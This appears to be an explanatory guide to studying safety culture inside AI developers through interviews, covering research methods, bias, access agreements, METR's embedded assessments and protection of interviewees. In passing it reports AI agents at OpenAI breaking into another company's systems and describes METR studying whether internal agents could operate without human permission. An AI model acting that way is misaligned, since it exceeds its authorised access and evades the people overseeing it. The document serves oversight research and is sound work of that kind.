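# How to obtain candid accounts of safety culture inside AI developers

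## What safety culture is and why insiders hold back

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk when its rules do not settle the matter. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. Researchers and regulators have since applied it to aviation, railways and, more recently, AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models.

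An AI developer's published policies and test results leave out much of what determines how safely it works. Only the staff know who raised a doubt before a release, what the manager answered, and whether that person ever raised another. Few outside checks exist that could replace their accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the rarity of organisational safety audits among the field's challenges. So researchers end up asking employees, who have reasons to stay quiet or to present themselves and their employer well.

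### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed a reactor. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on that meeting. People began using the term before it had an agreed definition. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that plant safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

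INSAG expected everyone in the industry to respond to this with "But this is what we do already", and saw that agreement as a problem. It therefore looked for tangible signs of safety culture, and insisted that staff can follow good procedures mechanically and still lack the alertness and judgement that safety needs. A manager asked in an interview whether the company has a good safety culture will probably also say yes, even if the company is careless.

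Definitions of safety culture have multiplied since. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body, gives several, including the Confederation of British Industry's "The way we do things around here", and acknowledges that no universal one exists. *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines it as shared values, actions and behaviours that show a commitment to safety over competing goals. Combining these is convenient for a regulator, but less helpful to someone trying to find out what is going on inside a company, because people's values can differ from their behaviour.

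### Culture, climate and practice

A hypothetical developer has 1,200 staff, 60 of them on safety teams. A written rule allows anyone to object to the release of a model. In a survey, nine in ten staff agree that objections are welcome, yet nobody has objected for a year.

The survey result measures safety climate, which is what staff say about safety priorities at one moment, usually in a questionnaire. The year without objections is a fact about safety practice, which is what people do about risk, such as testing, objecting, delaying or overriding. Safety culture would explain how the rule, the favorable survey result and the year without objections fit together, but those facts alone don't show what the explanation is.

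Perhaps engineers settle their worries with each other weeks before a release, leaving nothing to object to. Perhaps everyone outside the safety teams assumes that objecting is the safety teams' job. Or perhaps a colleague objected two years ago, management thanked her warmly, and she spent the next year on a project nobody wanted. Staff who remember that could still tick "agree" on the survey, because management did welcome the objection, but they would never object themselves. A researcher who has only the rule, the survey and the count of objections cannot tell these companies apart.

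### Three levels of culture and what each method reaches

The standard tool for analyzing such a case comes from the American psychologist Edgar Schein. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are.

Artefacts are everything a visitor could see or hear, including offices, jargon, ceremonies, organisation charts and how people behave in meetings. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein points out that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were also temples.

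Espoused values are what members say they believe or say they ought to do. Some guide behaviour, and others are aspirations or excuses. Hewlett-Packard espoused teamwork and consensus, but engineers in its computer division learned they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Basic assumptions are beliefs that have worked for so long that the group no longer notices holding them. Schein gives the example of an American manager in an Asian country who proposes a solution that his subordinate knows will fail. The subordinate keeps quiet because he takes it for granted that one never embarrasses a superior. When the plan fails and the manager asks what he would have done, the subordinate may even lie and blame bad luck. If an interviewer asked him whether he had suppressed a safety concern, he might sincerely say no, because it had not occurred to him that he could speak up.

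Research methods differ in how deeply they probe safety culture. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, examines each method in turn.

Documents mostly show an organisation's published values, which often describe what it would like to be. One example is AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 90% for a strong "speak-up culture", based on written commitments to anonymous reporting and to protecting those who report. The score is fair for the text, but the framework can't show whether anyone has used the reporting channel or what happened to them afterwards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that organisation charts, board minutes and public statements provide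 no insight into safety culture. Internal records can show a little more, because they preserve traces of practice. Guldenmund cites researchers who counted how often "safety" came up in several years of team minutes, and argued from the count that safety had no prominent place on the agenda.

Guldenmund says questionnaires reach "espoused values at best", and he would call research that relies on them alone a study of safety climate. Schein classes climate as an artefact instead, but neither would infer assumptions directly from a survey score. Surveys are quick and allow comparison between teams or before and after a change, but their answers can be hard to interpret. In a study of service departments at a Dutch steel company, communication about safety scored higher than any other topic. Guldenmund and his co-researcher took this for good news until they interviewed the workers, who had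 meant that there was too much talk about safety and that they were fed up with it.

Interviews also gather espoused values, but the interviewer can ask what an answer meant and ask about particular events, such as what the person did the last time they had doubts about a release. Accounts of such events are testimony about practice, which a researcher can try to check. Interviewers cannot uncover a basic assumption by asking about it directly, because the people who hold it are not aware of it.

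Researchers can observe behaviour directly. Two researchers watched the installation of a large machine at a Dutch dairy factory. According to the company's manuals, any work that outsiders did for it would be supervised, but the researchers did not see that supervision. Observation is slow, however, and people may change their behaviour when they are watched. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes.

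None of these methods reveals assumptions directly, so the researcher has to infer them. Schein's advice, reproduced in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to start by finding conflicts between what people do and what the organisation says it values, then work out what drives the behaviour. At the invented developer, the conflict is the unused rule. The researcher might guess that staff regard release dates as fixed. If the guess is right, worried employees should be asking for small fixes that fit the schedule, and almost never for a delay. The researcher goes back to look for counterexamples, revises the guess and repeats the process until new material adds nothing. Guldenmund admits that this process is creative and rather subjective, and he wants researchers to leave a trail that others can inspect.

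Auditors of AI developers may soon have to attempt something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they check that safety policies exist and also judge whether a company has a culture of seeking out hidden weaknesses before these cause incidents. Much of the evidence for that judgement would have to come from employees.

### Why staff stay silent

Some obstacles to candor exist in any workplace. At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School named oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, added that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds "no bad news" cultures and constant rush throughout the information technology sector, and counts both among the preconditions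 of disaster.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* discusses why employees of AI developers might withhold or alter what they tell an outside reviewer. They may fear retaliation from peers as well as managers, or see no point in talking because they expect nothing to change. The evidence comes largely from research on other workplaces, so it gives reason to expect these problems at AI developers but does not measure them there. Several features of these companies probably make these problems worse.

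Confidentiality duties are the most obvious reason insiders hold back. A dispute about whether a model was ready for release is hard to describe without mentioning the model's abilities or its release date, both of which may be secret. An employee who is unsure what they may disclose can avoid all risk by saying nothing. Non-disparagement agreements and gaps in whistleblower law also discourage employees from speaking. The company has its own legal reason to avoid candor, because if a review shows that staff knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly, a court may later treat that knowledge as evidence of negligence.

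Staff also have financial reasons to hold back. AI developers commonly pay them partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set period of service. Someone who loses the job early can forfeit the shares that have not yet vested. Candour can also cost colleagues money, since everyone who holds shares benefits from a successful release or a higher valuation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study in which collective rewards led employees to act dishonestly as a group.

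Few companies train the most advanced models, so the labour market is small. A reputation for talking to outsiders may hurt someone's chances of getting another job in the field. Former employees face this risk too, though they might otherwise seem like ideal witnesses.

Loyalty can keep people quiet even when they are not afraid. Many people join an AI developer believing that the technology is coming anyway and that their employer will handle it more responsibly than its rivals would. To them, a damaging disclosure helps a less responsible rival. They may hold back with a clear conscience, and a promise of anonymity will not help much because they aren't worried about being exposed.

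Public rivalry over which developer is safest reinforces this. Outsiders publish scores that compare developers' safety commitments, and some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. An employee can reasonably suspect that others will use an unflattering story against the company, and can be tempted to tell a flattering one instead.

Against all this, an outsider has one advantage. Employees sometimes tell an independent reviewer about problems that they have not shared with upper management.

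### Selection bias and self-presentation

These motives distort a study in two ways. Selection bias is error that arises because the people who talk to a researcher differ from those who don't. Self-presentation means shaping an account to make the speaker, the team or the company look better. Either can make the company seem better or worse than it is.

If 240 of the 1,200 staff at the developer described earlier held back an objection to a release during the past year, that is one in five. A researcher who interviews a representative sample of 30 staff should then find about six who report holding back, provided all 30 are candid.

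If management proposes the 30 people, perhaps only two of them held back, and the company looks better than it is. If the researcher instead finds people through a circle of disgruntled staff, perhaps 15 held back, and the company looks far worse, even though everyone in both groups told the truth.

The same representative 30 might shade their accounts. If four of the six who held back deny it out of loyalty, only two are left. If a release has since gone badly wrong, all six might speak up, and nine others who had no doubts at the time might claim that they did, because it makes them look perceptive. The count would then be 15, and the company would look worse.

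Either error would produce the same totals of two and 15, so nobody can tell from the totals which one occurred. Each error also needs its own remedy: better sampling for a list that management drew up, and more skilful questioning for the four denials.

Some selection happens before any research begins. People who think a developer is reckless may decline to work there, or may leave, so even a perfect sample of current staff would omit them. People who publish their views, as David Robinson did in his essay on OpenAI's culture, are also self-selected.

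### Candid and still wrong

In a candid account, speakers neither withhold nor alter what they know and believe, but the account can still be false. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model meant to identify patients who needed extra care, which used past spending as a proxy for how ill they were. Spending in the United States is lower for Black patients than for others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, and could have honestly told an interviewer so.

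An insider's position also limits what they know. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people in different NASA teams and contractors knew about the fault that destroyed it, but the organisation failed to put their knowledge together. Even a candid engineer would have had nothing to report if their team didn't know about the fault. Insiders also forget things. Guldenmund cites a comparison in which workers reported far fewer injuries when they looked back over a period than they had noted day by day.

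The Chernobyl inquiry that introduced the term "safety culture" accepted a partly wrong explanation from insiders. Soviet experts in Vienna attributed the accident to an unlikely coincidence of rule violations by the operating staff. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concedes that their explanation came from a model fitted to sparse and inaccurate plant data, and that INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, found it plausible and did not look for alternatives. The revised account gives much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that, when inserted, could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. The IAEA maintains that INSAG still stands by its general conclusions about the causes.

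It is harder to tell how much of the 1986 version was honest error. The chairman of a later investigative commission told NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, that the managers of the reactor's design bureau and of its scientific supervisory body had refused to give him the diagnostic data. The experts in Vienna heard a coherent story from well-informed people, but they would have heard one whether the speakers were mistaken or holding something back.

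## Fixing the question and negotiating access

"Is the safety culture good?" is a poor question to ask inside an AI developer. People will probably say yes, whatever the company is like. Two employees who agree on every fact can still answer differently if one compares the company with a rival and the other compares it with a nuclear power station. The question also doesn't specify a period, so a manager can truthfully answer it by describing something the company did three years ago.

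People find it easier to say what has changed than to judge how well their company does something. An engineer with no view on whether the company handles objections well may remember that a colleague's objection delayed a release last spring and that a similar one this autumn got no reply. The question can prompt such memories only if it names one practice, a period with a start and an end, and events that everyone involved can identify.

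### The example study

For example, researchers studying the invented developer with 1,200 staff might ask how its handling of safety objections before a model release has changed over the past 18 months. We call this the example study.

An objection here is any statement that the model should not be released as planned for safety reasons, made before the release to someone who could change it. A worried remark to a manager counts as much as a formal objection. Nobody used the formal procedure in the past year, so counting only formal objections would leave the researcher nothing to study from that period. Handling covers who received the objection, what they did about it, whether the release changed, and what happened to the person who objected.

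Suppose the developer released six models in those 18 months. Staff lodged five formal objections to the first two and none to the other four. The drop could mean that people gave up objecting, but the later models may also have been small updates that worried nobody. So the researcher asks about each release separately, including whether anyone had doubts about it. The wording has to leave room for any answer, because asking "How has the handling of objections improved?" would encourage staff to look for improvements to report.

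Only staff who were there for all six releases can make the comparison. If the developer had 800 staff at the start of the period, and 100 of them have left and 500 people have joined since, only 700 of today's 1,200 qualify. The other 500 can describe the recent releases but know about the earlier ones only from hearsay.

A company may want the study to ask instead whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* separates that question from whether the framework is adequate, and warns that vague commitments can turn a compliance review into box-ticking. OpenAI's first framework, for example, called its own risk thresholds "speculative". The example study asks what people did, so it can detect a change in practice even if the written rule has not changed.

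### Three routes to the staff

A researcher can reach employees through the company, around it, or after they have left.

| Route | Who controls the list of names | What the researcher can see | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the company | Management, unless it hands over the full staff list | Meetings, records and staff, as far as the agreement allows | Too many people whom management trusts, and caution among the rest |
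| Around the company | The researcher and whoever passes on names | What speakers remember and dare to tell | Too many people with a grievance, a public profile or a friend in the study |
| Through leavers | The researcher, working from public career profiles | Events up to the day each person left | Too many people who left unhappy, and little about recent months |

Only the employer has a complete list of staff. If management shares it, with teams and start dates, the researcher can use it as a sampling frame (the list from which interviewees are drawn) and work out which groups are missing from the interviews. But staff will know their employer agreed to the study and may think the researcher is working for the company. A company liaison can make this worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests appointing one to save everyone time, but a liaison who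 books the interviews also learns who gave them.

Recruiting interviewees without going through the company removes management's influence over who is chosen, but shifts the risk to those who speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation.

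Balesni is a dismissed employee relaying other people's fears, so his post is weak evidence of how common those fears are. But researchers can expect fewer replies after the dismissals, whoever is right about them, because employees decide whether to answer a stranger's message based on what they believe might happen to them. The case also makes the routes harder to distinguish, because the dispute was about contact with evaluators, and OpenAI itself was working with evaluators at the time.

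Former employees no longer have a job at the company to lose, though some still have shares, agreements and a reputation to protect. They can also distort a study of change, because they know the early months and current staff know the recent ones. Suppose the handling of objections has not changed, and half of former employees consider it bad, as do a fifth of current staff. A researcher who relies on former employees for the first nine months and on current staff for the last nine will see dissatisfaction fall from 50% to 20% and report an improvement that never happened. Researchers can avoid this by asking both groups about the same early releases and comparing their answers.

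The example study therefore asks the company for its full staff list and adds former employees found through public profiles. It keeps unofficial approaches to current staff as a fallback, because a company that discovers them is unlikely to grant official access afterwards.

### Terms to settle before the first interview

The researcher has the most bargaining power before work begins, when a company that wants credit for outside scrutiny has not yet earned it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest discussion of terms. It covers assessments in which outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and it recommends that the parties agree in advance on access, information handling, independence and legal protection. Most of these recommendations also apply to a study that consists mainly of interviews.

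**Choice of interviewees.** The researcher should draw the interviewees' names, and the company should not learn whose were drawn. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason. Under that rule, the company in the example study could exclude someone on medical leave but would have to explain why a whole release team was unavailable.

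No manager or company lawyer should attend the interviews, but this conflicts with ordinary security practice. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues list escorts, activity logs, company-managed devices and legal review of notes before they leave the building. The employer can also use any of these to find out who said what. The same authors acknowledge that too much control over notes and records can undermine an assessment's independence. In an interview study, researchers can avoid some of the conflict by agreeing on a list of forbidden subjects, such as model architecture, and keeping their own notes.

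A developer may offer to hire the researcher through its law firm, because attorney–client privilege can protect the findings from disclosure in court. But the privilege belongs to the client, so the company would decide whether anyone else saw the findings.

Before publication, the company gets a fixed time to correct errors and to request cuts within named categories, such as security details. It may not cut a finding for being unfavourable. The researcher keeps editorial control and states whether any cut affects the conclusions. The category "commercially sensitive" needs a narrow definition, or the company could use it to cut any mention of a release date.

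**Withdrawal.** Individuals should be able to withdraw without giving a reason. But a company that can withdraw after seeing the findings effectively has a veto over them. For developers that insist on an exit clause, Charnock and colleagues describe one under which the purpose and dates of the engagement still become public.

**Funding.** *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that auditors' reviews can be too positive because auditors want to keep large clients. Smaller audit firms may feel this pressure more, because one client can supply much of their income. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Even an unpaid reviewer needs the company's consent for the next review.

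**Escalation.** If an interviewee says that a manager removed a failed test from a release file, someone with authority should be told, and the agreement has to say who. Charnock and colleagues propose telling a senior employee responsible for safety first, then the board, and in exceptional cases a government body. They point out that a single employee may have reasons to downplay a finding, or too little power to act on it. In an interview study, escalation can also expose the source, because perhaps only four people knew about the test. Before each interview, the researcher should therefore explain what would trigger escalation and who would be told.

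### METR's Frontier Risk Report as a case

In early 2026 METR negotiated terms with four of the largest developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could have begun to operate without human knowledge or permission. The question is about software rather than safety culture, but it has the right form because it specifies an event and a four-week window. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so a later round could show change.

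Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. Some of that information came from a detailed questionnaire written by METR, which Charnock and colleagues report that all four companies answered. It covered the models' capabilities and how the companies used AI internally and monitored it. METR then prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information could be disclosed, and METR wrote the public report. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

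Asking four companies the same questions makes their answers easier to compare and reveals facts that no public document contains. But a questionnaire addressed to a company collects its official answer, and an engineer who disagreed would have no way to say so. Company answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey have the same limitation.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement for METR, because under earlier arrangements it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the four companies a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

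The companies had much more control over the raw material. A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. It concedes that a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims were removed without any note.

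This rule is defensible for METR's question because the conclusion can stand without descriptive detail, but in a study of safety culture that detail is often the evidence. If an engineer recalls that a vice-president answered her objection with a joke about the launch party, and the company cuts the joke, readers learn only that she objected and the vice-president replied. The example study needs a stricter rule, under which every cut is visibly marked.

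METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR still stands by its conclusions.

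Leaving out badly supported claims is good practice, but METR doesn't describe applying the same standard to flattering claims. If a researcher drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise, the report will be more favorable than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it is true. METR deserves credit for disclosing its practice, and readers should probably assume that less forthcoming evaluators face the same pressure.

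### How silent exit biases the published companies

METR's agreements let any company leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports before that approval, a company could see how they portrayed it before deciding whether to stay.

Imagine that ten companies join such an exercise. Six handle objections well and four handle them badly. After reading their private reports, three of the four leave, and so does one of the six, perhaps because of a merger. The published report covers the remaining six, five of which handle objections well. Readers see a success rate of 83%, when the rate among all ten was 60%.

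In general, if a share *p* of the participants are good, a good company stays with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*, then the expected numbers of good and bad companies that stay give a published share of

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This equals *p* only when *g* and *b* are equal, or in the trivial cases where the companies are all good or all bad. The more readily bad companies leave, the better the industry looks. Because the exits are unreported, readers don't know that the figure needs correcting, and they couldn't estimate *g* or *b* to correct it.

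The option to withdraw also affects companies that stay. When a company and the evaluator disagree over a sentence, both know that the company can withdraw its whole contribution, so the evaluator has a reason to give up the sentence.

None of this shows that a company left METR's pilot. The option to leave may also have persuaded four competitors to try an unprecedented process, which was arguably a fair trade for a pilot meant to test whether such a process works at all. It would be a bad trade for a ranking of companies. The simplest fix is to publish the list of participants at the start, so that everyone can see who is missing at the end.

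The example study covers only one developer, so a silent exit there would leave no report at all. The bias would then appear across studies, because the literature would include only companies that liked their results. Timing can also introduce bias. Charnock and colleagues note that developers who decide when a review takes place may choose moments when they expect favourable findings.

### Access to staff in embedded assessments

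By September 2026, evaluators had carried out two embedded assessments at AI developers, and both were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They were investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had come to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

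Charnock and colleagues see several advantages in giving evaluators access to a company's employees. People who build and run safety systems know things that nobody has written down. Evaluators can compare the company's formal account with employees' own experience, which makes it harder for the company to withhold something important. They can also follow up on unexpected answers immediately. If they attend meetings, they can see how people decide on a release and whether this matches the written process.

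Interviews take up staff time, and employees may accidentally reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment. Internal messaging channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy, so it is difficult to give evaluators access to only the safety discussions. The most serious problem for a study of culture is that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot observe.

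Charnock and colleagues do not measure these effects, but the concern about hidden discussions is reason enough to interpret the example study's data differently. Suppose evaluators gain access to the company's messaging system in month 12, and visible objections then fall from ten a month to four. Staff may have fewer worries, or they may be raising them in person instead. The researcher should record the start of access as a separate event, and ask people where they would voice a doubt today and where they would have done so a year ago.

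A predictable schedule can reduce candour by giving a company time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. Unannounced visits, which food inspectors and nuclear safeguards inspectors use, leave less time for this, but they are hard to combine with vetting and scheduled interviews. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Being there continuously would let evaluators see ordinary working days and follow a problem until someone fixes it. Evaluators may also befriend the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

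Their recommendations focus on risks from developers' internal use of AI. Broader safety and governance processes, including how people make and escalate decisions, appear in an appendix of further applications. An embedded assessment could meet all of their minimum recommendations without revealing what happens to an employee who objects.

### What became of the companies' commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators employee-like access. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators have no uniform set of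 rules.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work, and Anthropic said it would pay for that work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

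The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that it gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

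Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is so far the only one in the highest tier, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture.

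UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Employees then know they may talk, which removes one reason for silence, but this helps less if their complaint is about those colleagues. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports whether Anthropic agreed to them.

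On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, lasting four months for Apollo's team of six and six weeks for Transluce. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system and face limits on whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three researchers OpenAI had dismissed also regard the arrangement as a retreat. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support part of their criticism.

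One of those terms bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because employees can be mistaken and a single misremembered remark could be published as a fact about the company. Apollo's questions are mostly about how models behave, so test results and logs may often provide the independent evidence. The clause would be a much bigger problem for the example study. If six of 30 interviewees said that they had kept quiet about a doubt before a release, no log would record those unspoken doubts. OpenAI's clause would let the company decide whether that finding appeared, and if it refused, readers would learn only that the researcher had heard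 something.

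## Protecting the people who speak

A researcher can promise not to name interviewees, but they could still be identified through the courts, by their employer's security team, or by colleagues who recognise a turn of phrase. An honest researcher therefore promises specific actions, such as deleting a recording by a set date, and tells each interviewee what could still go wrong.

### Confidential and anonymous participation

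Participation is anonymous if the researcher does not know who spoke, and confidential if the researcher knows but does not tell. People often use the two words interchangeably, but an interviewer who calls a video interview anonymous is making a false promise, because the interviewer knows who is speaking.

Anonymity protects people better, because nobody can get a name from a researcher who never had it, but it also weakens the evidence. Someone who submits an account through a web form may not work at the company, may submit several accounts, and cannot answer follow-up questions. In the example study, the researcher could not check that an anonymous writer was there for all six releases. Single-use codes would stop repeat submissions, but if the company's email system delivers them, the company can record who received which code.

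The example study therefore relies on confidential interviews and adds an anonymous form for people who will not risk an interview. It reports the interviews and forms separately because it can confirm employment only for interviewees. Randomised response, which hides each person's answer even from the researcher, suits questionnaires better than interviews.

### Terms to agree with each interviewee

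Before consenting, an interviewee needs to know who is paying for the study, who will see the transcript, when it becomes too late to withdraw, and which disclosures the researcher would have to report to others. A signed consent form is itself a risk, because it may be the only document that links the person to the study. In that situation, American research rules let an ethics board waive the signature, and the researcher can then record spoken consent without a name.

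Some people use "off the record" to mean that a researcher may quote them without naming them, while others mean that the researcher may not use what they say at all. The researcher and the interviewee should settle the meaning before the interviewee says anything sensitive, because afterwards they may remember the agreement differently. The example study could offer three levels: quotable without a name, usable but not quotable, and usable only as a lead.

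Using an off-the-record remark only as a lead can still expose its source. Suppose only four people know that a test was removed from a release file, and one of them mentions it off the record. If the researcher then asks another of the four about it, that person will know that someone has talked and will have only three people to suspect. It is safer to ask every interviewee whether any results were missing from a release file, and to use the information only if somebody else volunteers it.

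Employers can usually inspect their own accounts, calendars, laptops and office networks, so all contact should go through the interviewee's personal phone and account, away from the office. End-to-end encryption protects messages in transit, but it does not help if someone searches the phone, which is what Mikita Balesni said his former colleagues at OpenAI feared. Showing an interest can also be risky. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, relays a former insider's claim that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account, but it is a good reason to send the study's first announcement to all 1,200 staff, so that receiving it does not single anyone out.

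The researcher keeps the list linking names to interview numbers on a separate encrypted device from the transcripts, and deletes each recording once someone has checked the transcript against it. Automatic transcription needs more care here than in most fields, because a service built on the studied developer's model could send an employee's voice to the employer. Software that runs offline on the researcher's own machine avoids this.

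Once the researcher deletes the key linking names to interviews, nobody can look up who gave interview 17, although the events she describes may still identify her. She can also no longer withdraw, and the researcher cannot return to her a year later to ask what has changed. A sensible time to delete the key is after speakers have approved their quotations and before publication. The terms agreed with speakers should include this date from the start. If a legal demand has already arrived, destroying the records can be an offence.

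Speakers approve their quotations because they know best which details would identify them, but they may also withdraw criticism because they have second thoughts about it. If speakers are sent ten critical and ten favourable quotations and withdraw four critical ones and one favourable one, the report will contain six critical quotations and nine favourable ones, and a balanced set of accounts will look favourable. The researcher can limit this effect by agreeing with speakers beforehand that withdrawing a quotation removes the words but leaves the interview in the totals, and by publishing how many quotations of each kind speakers withdrew.

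### How a court defeated the Belfast Project's promise

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. Some described crimes for which they or their comrades could still go to prison. The college was to keep each interviewee's tapes sealed until the interviewee died or agreed to an earlier release.

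The journalist Ed Moloney, who directed the project, had an agreement with the college that limited the guarantee of confidentiality to what American law allowed. The form that interviewees signed omitted that limit, so the people with the most to lose received the less accurate promise.

In 2010, after two interviewees had died, Moloney published a book based on their accounts. In 2011 British authorities investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville asked the United States for help under a treaty on criminal matters, and the Justice Department subpoenaed the relevant interviews. Boston College challenged the subpoenas in court, as did Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had interviewed the republicans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that academic researchers could not veto a criminal investigation. In 2013 it cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85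 to 11, and police in Northern Ireland received tapes that year.

Prosecutors then charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, alleging that he was the speaker the archive identified only as "Z". Bell was cleared in 2019 after the judge excluded the tapes as unreliable. The judge observed that a guarantee of secrecy leaves a speaker free to lie and exaggerate as well as to tell the truth, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that confidential accounts are candid.

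A lawsuit after an accident, or a company's case against a suspected leaker, could lead to a subpoena for a study's interview notes. California law protects journalists from being punished for contempt of court if they refuse to name a source, but that protection does not clearly extend to academic researchers, and federal courts give journalists less protection. The National Institutes of Health issues certificates that shield research data from subpoenas, but only for health-related research, and a study of how a company handles objections would not obviously qualify.

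Researchers can best protect interviewees by keeping little that a court could order them to hand over. Boston College needed to keep its tapes for decades because it was building a historical archive, whereas the example study needs a recording only until someone has checked the transcript. Its researcher can truthfully tell interviewees, "I will not name you unless a court orders me to. I will delete the recording within 30 days and the list of names before I publish."

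### What staff have promised their employer

Most interviewees have made promises that limit what they can say. A nondisclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even based on public information.

OpenAI required departing employees to sign broad, lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press reports that May, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, but according to Futurism, Vox later found his and other executives'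 signatures on paperwork implying that they did know.

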